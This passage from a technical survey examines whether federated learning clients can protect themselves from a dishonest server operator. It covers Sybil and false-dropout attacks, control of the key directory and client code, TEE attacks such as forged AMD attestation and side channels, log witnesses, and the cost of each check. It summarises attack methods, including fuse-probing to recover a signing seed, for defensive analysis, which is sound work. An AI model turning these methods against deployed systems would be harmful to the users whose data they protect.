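$$\frac{68}{0.0013} \approx 52{,}000$$

fake clients to have that many winners in an average round. With about 153,000, it could fill every place but one. With a two-thirds threshold, the false-dropout attack takes fakes equal to roughly a quarter of the minimum population, so the figure reaches millions only in a federation of many millions of phones.

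A dishonest directory would make the attack much easier. Lotto's directory generates the clients' secret lottery keys, so it could calculate in advance which round client 3 will win. It could then try keys for each fake client until it found one that wins the same round, which would take about 770 tries. The server would discard the other honest winners, and 199 fake clients would be enough to make client 3 the only honest participant.

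The cost argument is also weaker if one company runs the service, issues the accounts and keeps the directory, because that company can create an identity without showing anyone a document. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025), a study partly by Google researchers, assumes that the service provider can influence the directory and generate fake identities.

An operator has added its own clients before. In *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) point out that Google researchers once put 189 Sybil devices into the live training of Gboard for a research project. Boenisch and colleagues expect only well-funded attackers to do this, because devices cost money to buy and configure. But they add that two or three employees can typically approve a change to a company's code, so a few people could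 misuse the operator's powers without the company's knowledge.

The 189 devices could not have filled every other place in a user's cohort of 6,500, the size in Google's recent Gboard experiments, because that would take 6,499 devices. However, a server could run a smaller round unless the clients require a minimum size.

Boenisch and colleagues also measured how much protection honest participants give one another. They simulated a round with 50 participants, each holding 20 photographs, and replaced some of the participants with Sybils that contributed zeros and no noise. When the target was the only honest participant, a server that sent a crafted model could separate 87% of the target's photographs. The share fell to 40% with ten honest participants, including the target, to 13% with 30, and to zero with 40.

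The target's own small share of noise blurred the pictures, but the crafted model exposed many of them at several neurons, so the server could average the copies to remove some of the noise.

Publishing the directory in a log would help against impersonation, since client 1 could notice a key under its name that it never registered. It wouldn't expose client 4, because there is no real client 4 to object.

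### The program that runs the checks

The server's operator often also writes the client program that checks the server. In the design by Eichner and colleagues, the values that decide which server software a phone accepts are usually fixed in the client's code. These values can include hashes of approved programs and the keys of whoever may approve new ones. A list of trusted witnesses or Lotto's minimum population would probably be in the client's code too. An operator that controls this code can bypass a check by sending a single client an update that skips it.

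Daly and colleagues acknowledge that in Google's older system, owners could inspect the software on their phones only "with substantial effort". Reproducible builds make this easier. If everyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file, a researcher can read the code, compile it and compare the file's hash with that of the installed app. The researcher's findings then apply to every phone whose app has that hash. A public log of app versions also helps protect against someone sending one person a special version, provided that phones refuse to install anything outside the log. If two or three employees slipped a change into a release, the log would also preserve evidence of what they shipped.

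Google's new system applies both measures to the server's programs, but they are harder to apply on the phone. Eichner and colleagues explain that the client code has to go into existing apps, which may be proprietary or built by other companies in a way that nobody can reproduce. Phones also rarely have TEEs that could attest to the app. Google therefore publishes the source of the client code, which lets outsiders read the check but not confirm that a particular app contains it.

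In its response to an outside review by NCC Group (2025), Google also pointed to its work on binary transparency for Android and Private Compute Core, the part of Android that handles sensitive data on the device.

A client must still trust whatever compares the app on the phone with the log, which is normally the operating system. If an independent company makes the app, the app and the check are under separate control. Google supplies both Gboard and Android, so Gboard on Android lacks this separation.

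### The processor

Eichner and colleagues argue that the privacy of their system holds as long as either the processor's guarantees hold or nobody has compromised the rest of the platform. For a client that already distrusts the operator, only the first half counts. They also exclude physical attacks, side channels and processor flaws from what the first version of the system defends against. (A side channel is information that leaks through a program's behaviour, such as its timing or memory use, and not through its output.)

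Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found a way to forge attestation reports on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. These were the first to support SEV-SNP, one of the two TEE technologies that Google's system uses. Each chip signs its reports with a key derived from a secret seed and the version number $v$ of its firmware. In simplified form,

$$k_v = H^{255-v}(\text{seed})$$

which means hashing the seed $255 - v$ times. An attacker who breaks version 3 gets $k_3$ but can't work backwards to $k_4$, so clients can protect themselves by rejecting old versions. An attacker with the seed can compute the key for every version.

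The chip stores the seed in 256 fuses, each representing 0 when intact and 1 when blown. After startup, the chip prevents software from reading the fuses, but software can still blow them. The attack first uses a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021 to run the attacker's code on the chip's security processor. It then blows one fuse and restarts the machine. If the signing key changes, the fuse was 0; otherwise, it was already 1. Repeating this for every fuse reveals the whole seed.

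The attacker needs full control of the machine's software and the ability to rewrite its firmware, but doesn't have to open the case. A data centre operator has this access. AMD published a security notice about the first step. Its reply about the second step was that an internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack depends on an earlier vulnerability. Clients remain at risk, however, since the flawed startup code is a permanent part of the chip. An attacker can forge a report that shows the newest firmware, so the safe course is to reject all Milan processors.

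Zhang and colleagues controlled the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a server, and didn't need to forge anything. A hypervisor can't read a protected machine's memory, but it can mark all the memory pages as absent. The program then has to request a page each time it needs one, and the sequence of requests shows roughly what the program is doing.

Google deployed open-source code to discover new words for Gboard. The program counts how often each entry occurs, adds noise to the counts and releases only the common entries. In one test, every upload was "normal.com" except the last, which was either "normal.com" or "embarrassing.com". A second distinct entry made the program run longer, which was plain in the page requests. In a test of a simplified version with 99 Sybil uploads, a classifier could always tell which of two addresses the target had sent.

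A harder test used the 1,000 most popular websites, 301 of which had endings such as ".co.jp" that hint at the user's country or language. The attack always recognised whether the target's site was one of the 301. Its accuracy in identifying which one was 44% of the way from the accuracy of always guessing the most popular to 100%.

In Google's design, noise protects client 3 even if every other upload is fake, but these results show a limit to that protection. The noise limits what the released result reveals, but not what an operator can learn by watching the program run, and fake uploads make this kind of spying easier. Zhang and colleagues tried adding a random number of dummy entries, about 200 on average at the strongest setting. This largely hid the number of distinct entries in the noise-adding stage, but memory accesses in the counting stage still revealed the target. They tested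 a statistics program on their own machines, so they didn't show how much a training program would leak.

The maintainers of the affected projects acknowledged the problem and said they were strengthening their protections. The guarantees that Intel, AMD and ARM give for their TEEs exclude leaks through page requests and shared processor caches, so application developers have to prevent these leaks themselves.

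Related attacks use other signals. In *CounterSEVeillance*, Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues (2025) used the processor's performance counters to infer which branches a protected program took. The hypervisor could see 228 of these counters on fully patched AMD machines. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied similar leaks on TDX, Intel's equivalent of SEV-SNP. The table lists several more attacks that Shen and Qin survey.

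| Attack | Processors | Access needed | What the attacker gains | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shen and Qin | AMD Milan | Control of the host and its firmware | Forged attestation | Notice on the first step, no action on the second |
| RMPocalypse, Fabricked, StackWarp | AMD | Control of the host's software | Interference with protected memory or programs | Updates with new version numbers |
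| Gast and colleagues | AMD | Control of the hypervisor | A trace of the program's decisions | Protection planned from the Zen 5 generation |
| Zhang and colleagues | AMD | Control of the hypervisor | Patterns of memory use | Page and cache leaks out of scope |
| Hornetz and colleagues | Intel | Control of the host | Patterns of memory use | Out of scope in most deployments |
| BadRAM | AMD | A modified memory module, or sometimes only software | Access to protected memory | Partial fixes |
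| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD | A device between processor and memory | The same, despite checks at startup | Physical attacks out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD | A probe on the memory connection | An Intel attestation key, and patterns in AMD's encrypted memory | Physical attacks out of scope |

Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks because they require great sophistication and have no known remedy. The first reason has weakened, since Battering RAM describes its attack device as low-cost. Excluding physical attacks is also strange when the suspected party owns the building that houses the machines. It makes more sense when a federation rents machines from a cloud company with no stake in the data.

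Google no longer relies on hardware alone to protect individual data when it collects some of its statistics. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to keep finding side channels in TEEs, so they combine TEEs with a new form of secure aggregation. Each phone sends a single encrypted message, and the server adds up the messages without decrypting them, so individual data never appears unencrypted in the server's memory, even inside the TEE. The first use is to measure how well Android's on-device safety features work.

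Small committees of phones must help unlock the total. If Google could fill a committee with fake phones, the cryptographic layer would presumably fail, so this layer again depends on who the clients are. But an attacker would now have to defeat the hardware as well.

### Log operators and witnesses

In the design by Eichner and colleagues, a server can't show client 3 a false log without help, because a policy needs both Google's endorsement and the log operator's signature. Google could hide a policy from the public only with the operator's cooperation or a stolen copy of the operator's signing key. The operator couldn't hide one alone either, because it can't produce Google's endorsement.

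Witnesses raise the number of conspirators. If clients require $Q$ signatures from $N$ witnesses, a log operator that wants to show two different logs needs at least

$$2Q - N$$

witnesses willing to sign both. With 17 witnesses and 10 required signatures, that is three, or fewer separate parties if one team controls several witnesses.

If nobody reads the log, misuse of people's data can go unnoticed without any conspiracy. Daly and colleagues say that outside auditors can find out from the logs which programs may process people's data, but they don't name anyone who does so regularly. Google let an outside firm, NCC Group, review some of its TEE services, and NCC Group found a timing side channel that could identify users. Google replied that traffic from many users makes such an attack difficult. But such a review covers a system at one moment, while a monitor has to read every new policy,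 rebuild the software and understand what it does to the data. Volunteers may do this unannounced, but a phone has no way to check whether they do.

### Known organisations and anonymous phones

Hospitals and banks can avoid many of these dependencies. Daly and colleagues mention federations in which hospitals train on medical records and banks train fraud detectors. Ten hospitals can exchange public keys when they sign the contract, and they would notice if an unknown eleventh joined. They can compare model hashes by telephone instead of using a public log. Each can have its own staff or an auditor compile the software. They don't need Lotto, because, as Jiang and colleagues note, a federation of tens or hundreds of clients can include everyone in every round. But if all ten buy their software from one supplier and never inspect it, they depend on that supplier as much as phone owners depend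 on Google.

Hospitals also have to trust one another more than phones do, because there are so few of them. With ten hospitals and a threshold of seven, four colluders are enough for the false-dropout attack. The experiment by Boenisch and colleagues suggests that even ten honest hospitals only partly hide one another's data if their batches are small. Hospitals therefore have more reason than phones to inspect the model itself, and they are better able to do so because they can keep earlier versions.

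With phones, by contrast, millions of honest participants would hide one person's data well, but no phone can tell how many of the others are real. An independent key directory would help, as would an app maker that doesn't also run the server. For systems built on TEEs, Zhang and colleagues suggest that phones send their uploads through a gateway run by another company. The operator then can't make sure client 3's upload reaches a machine it is watching, unless it watches every machine or the gateway's owner cooperates.

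Boenisch and colleagues conclude that people should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise to protect themselves without anyone's help. The noise makes the model less accurate, so operators have little reason to offer that option. Gboard's users can opt out of training, but Boenisch and colleagues warn that people don't always have that much control.

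## What the checks cost

Most of the checks add little traffic compared with sending the model itself. A model with 10 million parameters at 4 bytes each is 40 MB, so the server sends 260 GB to give a copy to each of 6,500 phones, the cohort size Google used in its recent Gboard training.

### Bandwidth

A signed hash takes up 96 bytes, 32 for the hash and 64 for the signature. If the server forwards every client's signed hash to every other client, each client downloads

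$$6{,}499 \times 96 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.62 \text{ MB}$$

or 1.6% of the model, and the server sends about 4 GB in total. The server could leave out the hashes and forward only the signatures, which clients would verify against their own hash. That reduces the download to 0.42 MB, but a failed signature no longer shows which model the other client received.

Comparing hashes only with neighbours saves far more. Secure aggregation at this scale has to limit each phone to sharing masks with a set of neighbours anyway, because a phone that shared a mask with everyone would generate 6,499 masks of 40 MB, or 260 GB of random numbers. With 100 neighbours, it generates 4 GB, and the signed hashes come to about 10 KB.

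Having clients check only with their neighbours seems to lose little protection. If the server gives the honest model to client 3 and all its neighbours, and a crafted one to everyone else, client 3 finds no mismatch. But nearly all its neighbours have other neighbours with the crafted model, so they find a mismatch and leave. In the 2020 protocol by Bell and colleagues, as Ma and colleagues describe it, a client's neighbours hold the shares of its self-mask, so the server can't unmask client 3's update once they have left.

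Tying the masks to the model adds no messages. Each client hashes the 40 MB model once and appends the hash to its seeds, which is very little work compared with generating 4 GB of masks.

An inclusion proof in a log of a million entries takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Ten witness signatures add another 640 bytes. The server has to collect those signatures before each round, without involving the phones. Rounds in Google's older system took about 18 minutes on average, so a few seconds for the witnesses would add little to a round. To check the logged list of participants too, a client has to download it, and 6,500 public keys of 32 bytes each come to 0.21 MB.

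Lotto's lottery needs the most data, because every participant receives everyone else's winning number, proof and signature. Jiang and colleagues measured 1.3 MB of extra server traffic per round with 70 participants, which was negligible next to 6.56 GB for the model. But this traffic grows with the square of the cohort. For 6,500 participants it would be roughly

$$1.3 \text{ MB} \times \left(\frac{6{,}500}{70}\right)^2 \approx 11 \text{ GB}$$

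or 1.7 MB for each of them.

| Check | Extra download per client | Extra traffic from the server | Extra round trips for clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed hashes from everyone | 0.62 MB | 4 GB | One, or none if it shares the key set-up |
| Signed hashes from 100 neighbours | 10 KB | 62 MB | The same |
| Masks tied to the model | None | None | None |
| Log proof with ten witness signatures | 1.3 KB | 8 MB | None |
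| Lotto's draw and signed list | 1.7 MB | 11 GB | One for the draw and one for the signatures |
| Tests on the device | None | None | None |

Each of these checks adds at most about 4% to the traffic for sending out the model. For ten hospitals, the signed hashes would come to 864 bytes per hospital.

### Computation and waiting

Jiang and colleagues tested Lotto on rented cloud machines that stood in for phones, each with four virtual processors and a connection limited to 44 megabits per second. They tested populations of 100, 400 and 700 clients, with a tenth taking part in each round. Measured at the server, rounds took up to about 10% longer than with ordinary random selection, and network traffic grew by less than 1%.

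The participants' own time rose by up to about 40%. In the largest population, it went from 2.0 to 2.8 minutes when they trained a small image classifier, and from 24.8 to 33.9 minutes when they trained a language model. Jiang and colleagues attribute the increase to moving the selection onto the clients. However, the selection doesn't involve the model, so its computation is unlikely to have added nine minutes for the language model and less than one for the classifier. The participants probably spent much of the extra time waiting for the server and for one another. Waiting is a bigger problem for phones than for machines in a data centre, because a phone may lose its connection in the meantime.

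Checking the authentication codes in the scheme by Sultan and colleagues takes very little time. With ten intermediate servers and either 500 or 1,000 clients, a client needed about 3.8 milliseconds per round on a machine with two virtual processors. The model had 50,000 entries of 8 bytes each, or 0.4 MB. If the time grows in proportion to model size, a 40 MB model would take about 0.4 seconds.

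Most of that scheme's overhead comes from the intermediate servers, because each client sends a separately masked copy of its whole update to every one of them and to the central server. With ten intermediate servers, a phone would upload 11 copies, or 440 MB, compared with about 40 MB for ordinary secure aggregation. A federation that already has such servers can add the check with almost no extra overhead, but adding them just for the codes would make little sense.

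Their measurements also give a rough idea of how long signatures take. With 1,000 clients, an intermediate server's total running time per round rose from 0.05 to 2.5 seconds when the protocol had to withstand malicious participants. That is about 2.5 milliseconds per client, probably mostly for verifying the signature on each masked update. At that speed, a phone would need 16 seconds to verify 6,499 signed hashes, or a quarter of a second to verify 100. Signatures on short hashes should be quicker to verify than those on whole updates, and the prototype was written in Python, so an optimised app could probably be much faster.

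*NOMAI* measures its protections against malicious participants as a package, which includes both the comparison of weights and validation of the gradients. For 100,000 clients and a digit classifier with only about 500 parameters, the package raised each committee member's computation per training step from 0.28 to 0.46 seconds and its traffic from 28.8 to 47.0 MB. The number of communication rounds rose from 36 to 53. If each round takes 100 milliseconds, a training step takes 5.8 seconds instead of 3.9. The 17 extra rounds account for 1.7 of the 1.9 extra seconds, and the added computation accounts for the rest.

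Tests on the device need no communication, but they can take as long as the training. The behaviour tests of Carletti and colleagues measure the error and gradient of every example under two models, which takes about two extra passes over the client's data. This roughly triples the computation for a client that normally makes one pass, and adds about 40% for one that makes five. The trial steps of Wang and Li process 128 examples five times, or 640 in total. That is more than three times the normal work for a phone that makes one pass over 200 examples, but barely noticeable for a hospital with 50,000 images.

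Memory can be a problem too. Keeping the earlier model takes 40 MB of storage, which most phones can spare. But D-SNR compares the gradients of individual examples, and holding 128 of them at once would take about 5 GB, so a phone should compute them one at a time and keep only their lengths.

### Why an extra round trip costs more than data

Every time the server needs a reply from all the clients, some of them fail to answer in time. If 5% drop out at each step, a protocol with four steps ends with about 5,290 of the 6,500 clients, and one with five steps ends with about 5,030. The fifth step loses about 265 contributions, even if its message is only 96 bytes long. The server can lose fewer slow phones by waiting longer for them, but then every round takes longer.

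To address this problem, Ma and colleagues designed a system that sets up its secrets once, before training starts, instead of in every round. Training a network to recognise handwritten characters took about 40 minutes with their system and roughly 3.5 hours with the protocol by Bell and colleagues, at the same accuracy. They also point out that long protocols exclude weak devices, so the model learns mostly from people with powerful phones and stable connections. An extra check could make this bias worse.

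Google's experience suggests that a check which keeps phones busy for another minute could exclude many people. Of the 35.5 million phones available during 38 days of training under its older system, only 8.5 million contributed. Of the phones that received work, 43% never finished it. Daly and colleagues attribute this to interruptions, such as a phone no longer meeting the conditions for taking part, which include being plugged in and connected to Wi-Fi. These phones also had to train the model, so the figure doesn't show how many were lost to round trips alone.

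### Aborted rounds

Some checks stop the whole round if a single client fails to answer. Lotto, for example, requires a signature from every client on the list. If each client has a 0.1% chance of losing its connection during that step, all clients in a group of 70 will answer 93% of the time. In a group of 6,500, all of them will answer in only about one of every 670 attempts.

A large cohort therefore has to continue without the missing clients. This is fairly safe for signed hashes, as long as the missing clients leave the round and enough others remain. It would weaken Lotto's guarantee, because a dishonest server could remove more honest winners than the protocol now allows by withholding their signatures.

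Sabotage is harder to deal with than lost connections, since a single false hash can stop a round. Suppose one in 10,000 clients signs a false hash whenever it takes part. A cohort of 6,500 would then contain at least one saboteur 48% of the time. If an aborted round took as long as a completed one, training that should last 38 days would take about 73. With one saboteur in 100,000 clients, about 6% of rounds would fail.

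It would also help here if the server signed every model it sends, along with the round number. Clients would refuse to train on an unsigned model, and they would forward the server's signature with their own. If client 1 reports a different hash without a valid server signature, the others can ignore the report and treat client 1 as a dropout. A saboteur could then stop the round only with the help of the server, which can already stop training at any time. The extra signature raises the download from 0.62 MB to about 1 MB.

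*NOMAI*'s security definition allows corrupt committee members to force an abort by withholding messages or sending malformed ones. In the test with 100,000 clients, the 1,860 committees of 53 members included nearly all of the clients. If 1% of clients are corrupt, as the test assumed, about 1,000 committee members could try to force an abort.

Those committees also need more computation to tolerate lost connections. The main design assumes that every selected client stays online until the end of a training step. In the version without protection against malicious participants, tolerating five missing members per committee increased the computation for the digit classifier by 18%, and tolerating 20 increased it by 72%.

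Detecting a mismatch later also wastes more work. If signed hashes disagree before training starts, the phones have wasted a download. With masks tied to the model, the server detects the mismatch only after all the phones have trained and uploaded an update, which for this cohort wastes another 260 GB of traffic.

### Sharing a trip with the key set-up

In protocols that set up keys every round, clients may be able to exchange hashes without sending a separate message. Each client already sends the server a new public key to forward to its partners, and it can attach its signed hash to that message. If the hashes it receives don't match its own, it can stop before the next step, when it would send out encrypted shares of its secrets.

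This works only if the clients get the keys for verifying signatures from the key directory, not from the same exchange. They must also know the model's hash by then, so they have to download the model first. That takes about seven seconds for a 40 MB model at 44 megabits per second, and a phone with a slower connection might delay everyone.

If the server announced the model's hash first, clients could sign and compare it while the model was downloading, and reject the model if its hash didn't match. The comparison would then add no round trip and would not have to wait for the download.

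### Clients that send one message and leave

If clients don't set up keys every round, the hash exchange needs its own messages because it can't be combined with the key set-up. In the system by Ma and colleagues, the set-up happens before training, when nobody can know the hash of the model for, say, round 500. After that, an ordinary client sends only its masked update in each round and can then leave. Masks tied to the model are a natural choice for this system because they protect the client without requiring another message.

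*Willow: Secure aggregation with one-shot clients* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) also has clients send a single message. Daly and colleagues call it the successor to the 2017 protocol. According to *NOMAI*, clients encrypt their updates along with some key material, the server adds up the encrypted values, and a small group of decryptors helps it recover the total. Other helpers, called verifiers, check the addition if the server may be malicious. A client that waited for other clients' hashes would have to stay connected until they arrived, which the single-message design is meant to avoid. Masks tied to the model can't be used directly either, because the clients share no pairwise secrets.

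Because clients in Willow send only one message, they upload more data and the helpers do more work. *NOMAI* compares Willow with the system by Ma and colleagues for 100,000 clients. With a model of about a million parameters, a client uploads 5.1 MB in Willow and 4.2 MB in the system by Ma and colleagues. With about 500 parameters, it uploads 0.6 MB in Willow and 7 KB in the other. For the larger model, the busiest helper needs about two minutes per round in Willow, compared with 0.4 seconds in the system by Ma and colleagues. These figures come from the designers of a competing system.

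Clients in such protocols can still run tests on the device and use any check that arrives with the model, such as an inclusion proof or a joint signature from several servers. The decryptors could also compare hashes for the clients. Each client would attach its signed hash to its update, and the decryptors would not reveal the total if the hashes differed. Each decryptor would download 0.62 MB, and everyone else could leave as before. Clients would have to trust that enough decryptors are honest, as they already do for the decryption.

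Google's newer system also fits this pattern, because a phone verifies the log entries before it uploads its data and never waits for other phones. Daly and colleagues report that interruptions rarely prevented an upload, though preparing an upload also takes much less work than training a model.
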